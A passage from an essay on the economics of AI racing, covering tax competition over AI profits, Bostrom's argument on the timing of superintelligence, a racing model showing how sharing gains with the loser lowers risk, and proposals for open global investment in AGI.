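Tax competition is another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion in profit, split evenly between two countries that tax it at 30%. Each country collects $15 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20% and attracts four fifths of the profit, it collects $16 billion and the other collects $6 billion. The other then does better by cutting its rate to 20% too, which leaves each country with $10 billion.

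Companies can move profits on paper more easily than they can move data centres. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman) estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Companies can't move a data centre once it is built, but investors who expect a heavy tax will build the next one elsewhere.

A common minimum tax rate would limit this competition. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum for large multinationals in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from much of it. The leading AI companies are mostly American, so the minimum now does less to limit competition over taxing them.

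The consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer is safer for a country acting alone, because it applies where customers live, so a company can't avoid it by moving. But a country that also taxed AI systems directly, to reach reinvested profits, could drive them abroad. If the United States and China both taxed computing power, they could raise money and slow the race, but a country that did so alone would risk losing both the revenue and its lead.

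### What does a delay cost?

Slowing AI down also postpones whatever good it would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. If a person has 40 years left, but would live 1,400 years if they survived the launch of superintelligence, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 97%.

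The same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. It also compares launching now with never launching, but the choice about pacing is between launching now and launching later.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would end these deaths at once if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. A year's delay would then save lives if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule delays AI by 51 months. About 3% of people would die in that time, but the risk would fall from 75% to 5.8%, so waiting is clearly better. If the same delay lowered the risk only from 10% to 8%, launching early would save more people.

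Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This fits Amodei's view that researchers learn most about safety from models powerful enough to be dangerous.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only the interests of people alive now, leaving aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than a few years' delay. But giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, presumably because people who are old or ill have the least time to wait.

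People could keep using existing AI during a slowdown at the frontier. Under the common rule in Gan's model, nearly all the computing power that companies divert from research goes to their customers. Some medical advances could therefore continue during a pause, so it would do less harm than Bostrom's simplest calculation implies.

### Giving a rival part of the gains

If the loser of a race also does well, neither side has as much reason to cut safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (*e*) measures how much worse it is to see a rival succeed than to succeed oneself. If all that matters is how much each side receives,

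*e* = 1 − (what the loser receives / what the winner keeps).

If the winner keeps everything, *e* is 1. If it gives a third to the loser, the loser has half as much as the winner, so *e* is 0.5. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two teams when *μ*, which measures how much skill matters, is 1.

| Loser's share of the gains | *e* | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
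|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **10%** | 0.89 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| **25%** | 0.67 | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| **33%** | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **40%** | 0.33 | 0% | 50% | 30% |

A small payment does little to reduce the risk, but a large one can more than halve it. When teams know their own strength, sharing benefits works better if they also know each other's, so benefit-sharing and openness support each other. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the companies have at stake also cuts the risk, from 75% to 49%.

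*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states behind the frontier to join a treaty. But giving technology to a close rival would also help it catch up, which export controls are meant to prevent. Giving money instead would help the rival less directly.

Money may not help if a state mainly fears that the winner will dominate it, or doubts that the winner will keep paying. A cheaper way to lower *e* may be to show that the prize is smaller than it looks. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

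### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing the gains from AGI through ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their government, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. People around the world and foreign governments could buy shares. Bostrom considers this close to the present system and is not strongly committed to the proposal.

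The plan's main advantage is that rivals could buy their stakes now, while nobody knows who will win. They would own property under existing law instead of relying on a promise. Several competing companies could take part, so the plan would not require concentrating power in a single project. Investors who owned shares in all of them would also care less about which one won. But the same large funds already own parts of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which still compete fiercely.

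Ownership stakes in AI companies would have to be very large to change a government's behaviour. If Chinese investors owned 20% of the winning American company, and half of the gains from its AI went to shareholders and the rest to American customers and the US government, China would receive 10% of the gains. That would lower the risk in the table by only two to six percentage points. Shares would also do little for people too poor to buy them, unless governments bought some on their behalf.

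The plan also relies most on property rights between hostile states, where they are weakest. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A country with a decisive military advantage could simply ignore foreign shareholders. Governments already resist foreign ownership of AI companies. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, but ChinaTalk reports that a Chinese security review forced the companies to undo the deal.
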